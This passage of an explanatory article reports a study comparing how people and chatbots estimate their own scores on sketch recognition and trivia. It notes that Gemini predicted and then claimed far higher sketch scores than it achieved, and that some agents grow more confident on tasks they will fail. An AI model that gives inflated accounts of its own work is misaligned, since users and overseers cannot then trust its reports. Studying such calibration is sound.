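The clearest contrast was in recognizing sketches. People's estimates of their own scores became more accurate after the task, while both chatbots' estimates became less accurate. On average, Gemini identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches, but it had predicted about 10 beforehand and estimated more than 14 afterward. Some agents similarly become more confident while working on tasks they will fail.

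The study's full results are more mixed than Bittel's claim in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's article about the study, that only the humans appeared able to adjust. Haiku improved on both tasks it attempted, and Sonnet improved on trivia. People's improvement on the university questions was too small to be statistically clear. On trivia, they went from being about right on average to underestimating themselves, guessing that they had scored 9.7 out of 22 when coin flips would have scored 11.

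People weren't consistently better than the chatbots at spotting their individual mistakes, either. On trivia, people's confidence in each answer had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, compared with 0.65 for Sonnet. On the sketches, people scored 0.79 and ChatGPT 0.76. The chatbots were free versions from 2024 and early 2025, so these results don't show how today's models would compare.
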